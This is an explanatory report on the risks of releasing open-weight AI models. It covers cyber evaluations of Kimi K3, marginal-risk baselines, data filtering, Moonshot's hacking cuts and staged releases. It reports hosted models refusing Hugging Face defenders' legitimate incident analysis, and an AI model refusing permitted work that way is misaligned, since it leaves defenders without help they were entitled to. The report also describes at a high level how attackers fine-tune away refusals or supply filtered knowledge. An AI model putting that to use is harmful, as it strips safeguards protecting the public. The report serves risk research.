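Governments have tested some Chinese models themselves. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It failed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in all 41 tasks, while the leading closed models succeeded in 20 on average. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

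Moonshot's safeguards didn't stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this, so removing its refusals would probably have made little difference to the results, as was the case with gpt-oss's hacking. UK AISI and CAISI didn't train the model further, so their results don't show how much more training could improve its hacking.

### What a reassuring result can prove

When a developer tries to make its model dangerous and fails, somebody else may still succeed. Strictly speaking, such tests only raise the lower limit on what attackers could get out of a model, although Z.ai and Concordia AI write that they give a tighter upper limit. If the developer's best attempt scores 40, outsiders can reach at least 40 with the same methods, and perhaps more with better ones.

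An outsider might have better training data than the developer. OpenAI's training set for hacking contained no real flaws that software makers didn't yet know about, which an intelligence agency may have collected. An outsider might also alter the model differently, for instance by merging it with another model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have studied fine-tuning far more than other kinds of tampering, that small changes in the training settings can alter the result, and that testing every combination is impractical.

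OpenAI replies that it used its own best methods and a budget that few attackers have, and that assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. This argument is convincing about amateurs and most criminals, though less so about a government that has excellent biological or hacking data but no leading AI company.

An attacker can also simply try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

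chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 11% after 12 attempts and 63% after 100. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, someone who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought a rich attacker might manage this when searching published code in private, but that needing so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

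The software around a model gets better even if the weights never change. Someone can connect an old model to new tools, or have several copies divide up a task. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple set-ups and acknowledge that more elaborate ones have produced better results elsewhere. They tried several ways to improve the model's results, with little success, but they could only use methods that existed in 2025.

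Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend retesting a model whenever its tools or its ability to act on its own change materially. A model that barely passes on release day could fail a year later, even if no one has retrained it. Once the weights are public, a bad result can only warn defenders, so a developer should require a comfortable margin below the threshold before release.

The tests also don't measure harm itself. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless questions about laboratory work, and a person who gets good answers still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a high score can exaggerate the danger. Tests on simulated networks can exaggerate it too, because those networks often have no defenders. But a question-and-answer test can miss the help that a person gets from weeks of conversation with a model.

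Trials with people come closer to real use. Researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave one group of novices several leading AI models and another group only ordinary internet search. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the group with AI models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks. However, the researchers asked the novices only to answer questions, not to make anything.

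Thinking Machines calls safety testing "an imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model can do in the real world. OpenAI's researchers describe their estimates as noisy, but argue that a model that does badly on hacking tests is probably missing skills it would need for a real attack. That seems right for gpt-oss. Five networks are a small sample, and a model that could complete 45% of such networks would fail all five about once in 20 times if they were chosen at random. But four of the five were easy, and gpt-oss couldn't complete any of them without hints.

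The argument will become less reassuring as open models improve. Less than a year after the gpt-oss study, Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small company network on its own. The developer of a model like that can no longer argue that it is obviously incompetent, and has to say which attackers it would help and by how much.

### Testing for a particular attacker

Zhang argues that developers should describe the attacker before they design the test. He looked at how twelve AI companies described attackers in their published safety policies, as of April 2026. Magic, a start-up, was unusually precise about hacking, describing the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax,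 two major publishers of open weights, had made few such disclosures.

A test result is hard to interpret without a description of the assumed attacker. A test that allows five attempts may represent an attacker with little time, while one that allows 100 may represent a patient, well-funded group. Two companies could report the same score on the same test while assuming very different attackers.

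Zhang proposes six characteristics, each with four or five levels, and gives two worked examples. The first is a radicalized graduate student in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory. The second is a group of five criminals who hack for money.

| Characteristic | Lowest level | Highest level | Student | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into existing services | Makes new breakthroughs | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
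| Knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organization | One person or a tiny cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Facilities and equipment | Publicly available | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A company that called both of these attackers "moderately capable" would miss what each one lacks. The student already knows the biology, so a quiz would show little about how much the model helps. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps trained biologists with planning. The criminals know less about their target, so he would test whether the model speeds up their research and lets them use methods that normally take more expertise.

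The levels aren't easy to apply, even in Zhang's own examples. He describes the student as having little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer services, which fits level 1, but assigns level 2. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but he places them at a level meant for people who own it. Two companies could easily disagree about which level applies, but at least they would have written down their assumptions, so others could see where they differ.

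Open weights also make it harder to describe a single attacker, because one person can alter a model and another can use it. Z.ai and Concordia AI distinguish four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with one powerful machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like those of an AI company. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result, which ordinary users can then download without special skill.

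OpenAI's study of gpt-oss made this division. It assumed an attacker who was an expert with at least $1 million of computing, but its threshold for biology concerned help for novices. To test that combination properly, a developer would train the model with the expert's resources and then measure in a controlled trial how much the altered version helped real novices. OpenAI did the training thoroughly but relied on benchmark scores to judge how much the model would help novices.

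## Judging a release against what is already available

Worst-case testing tells a company how dangerous its model could become. But people who can't get that model may simply use another one, so many companies also ask how much a release would add to the danger that already exists. This addition is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the company publishes − expected harm if it doesn't

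Expected harm is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, added up over all the outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using existing tools would carry out 200 successful attacks on small firms next year, at an average cost of $50,000. If the company expects 204 attacks after it releases the model, the marginal risk is four attacks, or $200,000. Perhaps 150 of the 204 attacks would involve the new model, but nearly all of those would have succeeded with other tools. The marginal risk could be negative if the model helped defenders more than criminals.

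A company that doesn't compare its model with those already available might withhold one that would add little or no risk. If five equally capable models are already free to download, withholding a sixth deprives hospitals and researchers of a useful tool and does little to stop criminals. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends this comparison for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but recommends measuring the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

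### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
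4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of dangers such as phishing and biological weapons, and found that six left steps incomplete. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but they didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

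The researchers also judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because hackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had succeeded with an open model. They found considerable marginal risk and few plausible defences for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and simpler AI tools already made these possible, but open image models let amateurs make such images of a particular person, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop.

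The conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but is less so now that anyone can download a model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company has to redo the analysis for each release, using the sixth step to decide which assumptions to check first.

Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that the method can settle whether to publish. It doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

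### Choosing the comparison

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on comparisons with existing models when they decided to release gpt-oss and Inkling, respectively. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Meta also wanted to make sure that open versions of its new models "don't add new levels of safety risk".

Companies don't agree on what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice can determine the result, as this invented example shows for a new model with a danger score of 60.

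| Comparison | Its danger score | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 20 | 40 |
| The company's previous model | 50 | 10 |
| The best open-weight model | 57 | 3 |
| The best closed model, without its safeguards | 70 | None: the new model scores 10 lower |

The best open-weight model already available is usually the fairest baseline for judging what a new release would add. Comparing the release with what a closed model can do without its safeguards is misleading, because criminals can't normally use the closed model that way. A company should therefore compare its model with the closed one as outsiders can use it, allowing for how often the safeguards fail.

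Price also matters, because a model that adds no new ability may still add risk by making an existing one much cheaper. Z.ai and Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the added risk as minimal only when a model's abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The framework notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

### How small increases add up

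Suppose the most dangerous model that anyone can download has a level of 100 on some scale of expected harm, and every company follows the same rule: a new model may exceed the most dangerous available one by no more than 5%. Each release then becomes the comparison for the next:

level after n releases = 100 × 1.05ⁿ

After ten releases the danger has risen by 63%, to a level of 163, even though every company followed the rule and reported its results honestly. The steps also grow, from 5 points for the first release to almost 8 for the tenth. Limiting each step to a fixed 5 points would slow the rise, but the level would still reach 150.

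Bengio and colleagues also warn, without the arithmetic, that small increases can compound into a substantial rise in total risk even if each one looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls it "a slippery slope" to make open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel apply the criticism to gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They acknowledge that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible, but object that it relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight.

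Companies may not even notice the increases. On a test of 40 hacking challenges, a model that solves 21 does 5% better than one that solves 20, and a company could reasonably call the two equal. After ten increases of 5% each, a model would solve about 33.

The comparison can also mislead when several companies are about to publish similar models. Each can count the others' models as substitutes and conclude that its own adds nothing, even if the models together add a great deal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could all behave recklessly, partly because each expects the others to.

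A more capable model may do less damage than its predecessor if software makers fix flaws faster than attackers can find them. Z.ai and Concordia AI therefore base their thresholds partly on how well society can withstand misuse. A company that compares its model only with rival models won't find out whether defences have kept up.

### Three ways to limit the total

The next table applies different rules to the same ten models, each 5% more dangerous than the one before. It assumes that developers withhold any model that fails.

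| Rule | Models published | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline: at most 5% above the best available model | 10 | 163 |
| Fixed baseline: at most 20% above the starting level | 3 | 116 |
| Absolute ceiling: never above 150 | 8 | 148 |
| Moving baseline, with a review after every five releases that stops further increases if the total rise exceeds 20% | 5 | 128 |

On a single scale, a fixed baseline with an allowance is equivalent to a ceiling, so allowing 20% above a baseline of 100 is the same as setting a ceiling of 120. In practice, a company has to estimate what people could do without the new technology to set a fixed baseline, whereas to set a ceiling it has to decide how much harm is tolerable.

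OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold in biology against a fixed baseline, comparing the model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore can't lower the standard just because somebody has since released a more helpful model. But each year it gets harder to reconstruct what a novice could have done in 2021, or to find volunteers who still work as people did then.

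*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how much work such an estimate can take. Its researchers first used historical rates, case studies and incident reports to estimate the risk in a world without language models. An expert in the relevant field then reviewed each scenario in full. To test this review, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them.

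A ceiling avoids the question of what people could have done without the release, but companies have been reluctant to say how much harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on whether they had defined this in terms that outsiders could verify, and every one scored below 25%. A ceiling also requires companies to withhold a model that exceeds it even after somebody else has published an equally dangerous one, when publishing another might change very little. Marginal risk was meant to correct this problem.

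Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. This is the least restrictive approach, and it lets reviewers take better defences into account. But reviewers can't recall published weights. In the table, they discover a 28% rise when they had meant to allow only 20%. More frequent reviews would catch the rise sooner, but only if somebody adds up the releases of every company.

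One compromise would be to allow small increases in risk below a ceiling and none above it. A company could then publish a model above the ceiling only if it was no more dangerous, and no cheaper to misuse, than one already in wide use. This would keep the main benefit of judging models by marginal risk, because a company wouldn't have to withhold a model that added none. Above the ceiling, the danger could no longer grow by 5% at a time, though errors in the tests might still let it creep up. But nobody could publish an open model that exceeded both the ceiling and the risk of what was already available, however useful it was.

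### Staying behind the closed frontier

A related rule is to publish only models that trail the best closed ones. In his August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Ben Brooks described an unspoken consensus of "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI generally keep their most advanced models closed.

The case for the rule is that companies learn about a new ability while they can still control it. If customers of a hosted model discover an unexpected way to misuse it, the developer can block them, and other companies know what to test for before they publish anything similar. Brooks accepts much of this and agrees that people better understand the risks of models behind the frontier.

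He objects that companies and governments are restricting a useful technology on weak evidence. He thinks they should weigh their confidence in a risk estimate as well as the likelihood and severity of the harm, and he points to experts' disagreements about cyberattacks, pandemics and loss of control over AI. Others besides developers can also prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests.

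Brooks also worries that if open models always trail closed ones, a few large companies will control the best AI, and hospitals, small firms and governments that need it will have to rent it from them. He would allow open release by default. If necessary, he would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document their reasons for releasing the model.

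Part of Brooks's argument is weaker now. He wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", but less than a year later Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a simulated company network. His concern about dependence on a few companies is as valid as before, since closed models can now do more of what people need.

The rule also does less for safety than it seems to, because it delays dangerous open models without limiting how dangerous they can become. Suppose the danger of the best closed model doubles every year, and open models must stay six months behind. An open model would then be about 29% less dangerous than the best closed one on the day of its release, but the danger of open models would still double every year.

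This standard is also hard to apply, because a model can be behind others overall but ahead in one dangerous skill, as GLM-5.3 was on one hacking test. A company would have to compare its model with others separately for each danger, and it can't make that comparison with models its rivals haven't released.

Z.ai and Concordia AI use a model's distance from the frontier to decide how much checking it needs, rather than whether a company may publish it. They recommend the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring for a model that exceeds the best closed ones, standardized tests for one that equals them, and simpler checks for one well behind. This seems a better use of the comparison, because uncertainty is a good reason to test more, and a model that has passed demanding tests shouldn't have to wait merely because it is new. But even a model well behind the frontier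 may need thorough tests if frontier models are dangerous.

### When a rival releases first

Some companies' safety rules take rivals' releases into account. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risk had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

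Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. The third condition is the most important, and its meaning depends on the baseline OpenAI uses to measure overall risk. If the baseline is the risk before the rival's release, the condition could stop OpenAI from following a reckless competitor. If it is the risk afterwards, OpenAI could match the competitor while adding little, because the competitor has already caused most of the increase. The public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders ask which baseline OpenAI had used.

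Google DeepMind has a looser provision. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, version 3.0 of its framework lets the company justify a deployment by the marginal risk it adds relative to competitors. The evaluation found no specific method for this judgment, only a "holistic" assessment and a balance between safety and innovation, and marked the company down for the lack of one.

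The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which took effect on April 7, 2026, has no clause that relaxes its requirements after a rival releases a model. Meta compares each new model with similar ones, including other companies', to anticipate risks and choose tests. The framework defines the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent as things that people can't currently bring about "without access to general-purpose AI", so a competitor's new model doesn't change the baseline.

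The second version of Meta's framework also relies less on marginal risk than the first. Meta used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could pass if another one offered the same help. It now asks mainly whether the model would "substantially contribute", which it defines as being a material factor. A model can be a material factor even if criminals have alternatives. The framework used to cover only models that exceeded the most advanced ones. It now also covers models that equal one Meta has previously judged dangerous, and any that took more than a set amount of computing to train.

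Meta relaxed its rules in another respect. The first version barred the release of a model that reached the High threshold, but the second allows deployment if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Filters and account checks might achieve that for a hosted model. But attackers can train away an open-weight model's safeguards, so under these rules Meta would have to remove the dangerous ability itself before publishing the weights of a model that reaches High.

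## Removing dangerous abilities and staging access before release

If a model looks too dangerous to publish, the company can try to remove the dangerous ability from the weights instead of keeping the model private for good. Meta's own rules would require this before it published a model that reaches the High threshold. A company can also give some people early access and publish the weights later, so that defenders have time to prepare. Moonshot did some of both with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

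### Why refusals are easier to remove than missing knowledge is to restore

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous questions near the end of training. By then it has learned from a large part of the internet, including whatever the internet contains about dangerous viruses, and that knowledge stays in the weights after the model learns to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a "wrapper" on top of a model's abilities. An attacker therefore only has to train the model to stop refusing, and a few hundred examples can be enough.

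If the training text never included the dangerous material, the attacker has nothing to uncover. They have to find the material, which may be scattered through specialist journals, and train the model on it. That takes more text, more computing power and enough expertise to judge the material's quality.

A developer can create this kind of ignorance by filtering the training data, but it has to choose what to leave out before training. If it discovers a new danger afterwards, it has to retrain the model from the start to get the same protection. Filtering may also make the model less useful to honest specialists, such as vaccine researchers.

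### Training models without dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone build a weapon. As a stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge, they used fairly harmless facts, such as how scientists modify viruses in the laboratory.

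In the filter's first step, a simple program searched the training documents for words from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these words to need further checks and were kept. A small model then classified the rest by their meaning, so that an ordinary article about flu vaccines wasn't removed just because it mentioned pathogens. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

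The researchers also tried skipping the second step and removing every document the word list flagged. This stricter filter removed 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the selected text used at the end of training. The milder version filtered the main text the same way but applied both steps to the selected text, removing about 5% of it.

The result was hard to measure because the standard test, WMDP-Bio, gives four options per question, and always picking the longest one gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense held up.

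Next, the researchers attacked their own models by training them on the kind of text they had filtered out. They used the 24,453 documents twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole attack, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added at the end of training.

Filtering also held up better when models were fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Circuit breaking, a rival method, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a customer might. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

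Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be a shortage of good data, since the documents and questions for WMDP cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But if one capable group does this work and posts the retrained model, others don't have to repeat it.

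The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology by having an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixing the results into the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### What filtering leaves in place

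A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well. An attacker can therefore paste in the right papers or connect the model to a search tool that finds them.

The researchers point out that a person with such a search tool could read the papers without the model. That is a fair reply when the answer is in one abstract. It is less convincing when a strong model can go through thousands of papers and combine them into a plan, which most people could not do on their own.

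Circuit breaking helped when an attacker supplied dangerous text, because it made the models bad at using the text even when it contained the answer. Models with both defences did best overall. But none withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them and also supplied the text, and anyone with the weights can do both.

For a closed model, this weakness can be an advantage. The developer could keep sensitive biology out of the model and connect it to a database of that information only for vetted users. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot restrict the information this way.

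Filtering also seems to work for some dangers but not others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to help with a biological weapon, but no special facts to be abusive or obey a harmful request.

Thinking Machines similarly argues that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific procedures and results that nobody could work out by reasoning alone. But it treats filtering as an open research question, because a very capable model might reconstruct what the developer removed, and dangerous science may overlap too much with ordinary science to be filtered out. The 6.9-billion-weight models can't settle this question, because they were weak even for their size.

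Several leading developers have said that they filter their training data. When O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't give developers much credit for filtering.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability is harder to remove than knowledge of viruses, because a model that writes and debugs software well already has much of the necessary skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot still tried, taking cyberattack-related material out of the training so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, the company removed this material from both the training texts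 and the simulated environments in which the model practises tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and ran both through its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

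The uncut version scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the released version 48 points higher, so the cuts prevented about a sixth of the improvement that training would otherwise have brought. The released model failed twice as many tasks as the uncut one (19% versus 9.5%), but that difference may matter little to an attacker who can choose among targets and try again.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of later training, so the new model started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. This limited what the cuts could do. O'Brien and colleagues kept the material out of training from the beginning, so Moonshot's result is weak evidence of how well that method would work for hacking.

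The scores also don't show how long the reduction will last. They cover the two models as Moonshot trained them, but an outsider can train the released one further on hacking challenges, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Regaining nine or ten points may be easy for a model that already solves 81% of the tasks, though this would have to be tested.

By Moonshot's figures, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from about five points ahead of DeepSeek's open model to about five points behind it. That helps Moonshot argue that the release added little risk beyond what open models already posed. But the model isn't harmless, since AISI still found it about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.

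Judging by its coding results, Moonshot gave up little performance to get there. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. The company may also have been thinking of regulators. InternetUA reports that a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically.

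Whatever its reasons, Moonshot set a useful example by training the uncut version and publishing both scores. Without that comparison, readers would have seen that hacking ability had more than doubled since July but could not have judged whether the cuts had any effect.

### Staged releases from GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and publishes the weights last. The stages have become much shorter since 2019. Most of the dates below come from Commey, whose release records run to September 2026.

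| Model | Access before the full weights came out | Days from announcement to full weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Smaller versions of the model | 264 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot's hosted service | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Security partners and Z.ai's subscribers | 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot's hosted service | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss | No waiting period | 0 |

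Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on July 16. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of its hacking ability on July 23, and Moonshot released the weights on July 27. Four days is too little time for a hospital to act on the findings. Forkast criticizes Moonshot for releasing the weights after the institutes had found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent attacks. In Moonshot's defence, the institutes had also found the model well behind the best closed models.

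The waiting period may last longer for people without powerful hardware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialized chips, so small hospitals and most petty criminals can't use the weights on the day they come out. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the danger of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But people can rent the hardware, and developers often distil large models into small ones.

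Z.ai gave a more explicit safety reason for delaying GLM-5.3's weights. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to Z.ai's documentation, the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected and improved most in the later stages of an attack. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights to strengthen its protections. It missed its planned release date and published them on August 28.

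Security specialists worked with the model before anyone could download it. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3 (2026)* names two universities and several Chinese security firms as partners, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They and Z.ai found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high severity. Z.ai reported these results when it launched the model, so the partners had presumably started earlier.

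However, *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model (2026)* reports that the model was available immediately through Z.ai's coding subscription. Any subscriber, not only defenders, could therefore use it during the two weeks after the launch, although Z.ai could still watch for misuse and close accounts.

Z.ai's protections also suited its hosted service better than the weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence (2026)* lists screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. People who download the weights can leave out the first two and train away the third. The delay could have a more lasting benefit if software makers used it to fix the flaws the partners had found, since a fix still works after the weights are public.

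The two-week delay is also no longer than many Chinese developers wait for commercial reasons, so it gives little evidence that safety concerns held up the release. A stated condition for ending the delay, such as fixing a certain share of the serious flaws, would have been better evidence. Even in November, Z.ai and Concordia AI wrote in their joint framework that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

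### Thinking Machines' plan for wider access

Thinking Machines has published a more general plan for releasing models in stages. It is meant for more capable models than Inkling, and gives each kind of access its own purpose:

| Kind of access | For whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Vetted defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before the public has the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
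| Direct study of the weights | Vetted safety researchers | Learn how safeguards fail and how dangerous the model could become |
| Monitored hosted use | The public | See how people misuse the model while the developer can still respond |
| Published weights | Everyone | Let people run, study and change the model freely |

Anthropic has already used the first of these in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of trusted organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. For the second, Thinking Machines cites the winners of a US government contest, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

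Hosted fine-tuning lets users adapt a model with their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can monitor what users do and end their access. Thinking Machines thinks this captures most of the benefits of openness, with more risk than ordinary hosted use but less than publishing the weights. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it earns money from models that stay at this stage. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't give users the privacy or permanence of a local copy.

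Letting researchers study the weights directly risks a leak like that of Meta's first Llama model. A developer could reduce that risk by having researchers work on its computers, though this would make them somewhat less independent.

At each stage, the company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so the sequence isn't fixed and need not end in publication. Defenders learn by working with capable models, but any group given access may include someone who will misuse the models. The company also has to move through the stages quickly, because lessons from one model become less useful as better models appear.

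Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage of its release plan, how much uncertainty it would accept, or which changes in a model's abilities or accessibility would make it pause. It also hasn't said how to measure whether society is ready. Without these criteria, two people could follow the plan faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

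### Whom a delay holds back

The case for delaying release depends on the assumption that delay slows attackers more than defenders. Commey examines this assumption with a model of three groups: sophisticated attackers such as state agencies and organized criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and the many defenders who look after ordinary software and networks.

If a company withholds a model, members of each group may still find a substitute, for instance through theft or distillation. Commey gives each group a rate per year, written as λ, at which it finds one. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, and:

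chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Immediate publication raises that chance to 100%, so the increase for each group is 100% minus its chance without immediate publication. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and a period of one year.

| Group | Rate | Average wait | Chance of a substitute without publication | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
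| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0 | Nearly 100 points |

At these rates, withholding the model slows defenders more than the most capable attackers, and it doesn't delay a state that already has an equivalent model. But publication helps opportunistic attackers most, because they had few other ways to get such a model. A company that worries mainly about amateurs therefore has a stronger case for waiting than one that worries mainly about foreign intelligence services.

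The rates could also be reversed. If attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, publication adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. The same access may also be worth more to attackers, who need to find only one weak point, than to defenders, who have to fix many and get people to install the repairs.

Defenders can lack useful access to AI models even when good ones exist, as happened in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but hosted models refused to help with their requests, which contained real attack commands. Staff did the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the sensitive records in-house. One incident can't show how often this happens, or how much the open model contributed.

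Commey suggests two remedies that don't require publishing the weights. A provider could set up an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with isolated workspaces, detailed logs and a review afterwards. Alternatively, an organization that runs critical services could install a vetted model on its own systems in advance.

### Whether defenders can act in time

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does. It helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives defenders a deployment rate, μ, which works like the rates above. If λ is now the attackers' rate:

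chance of deploying in time = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × length of window in years))

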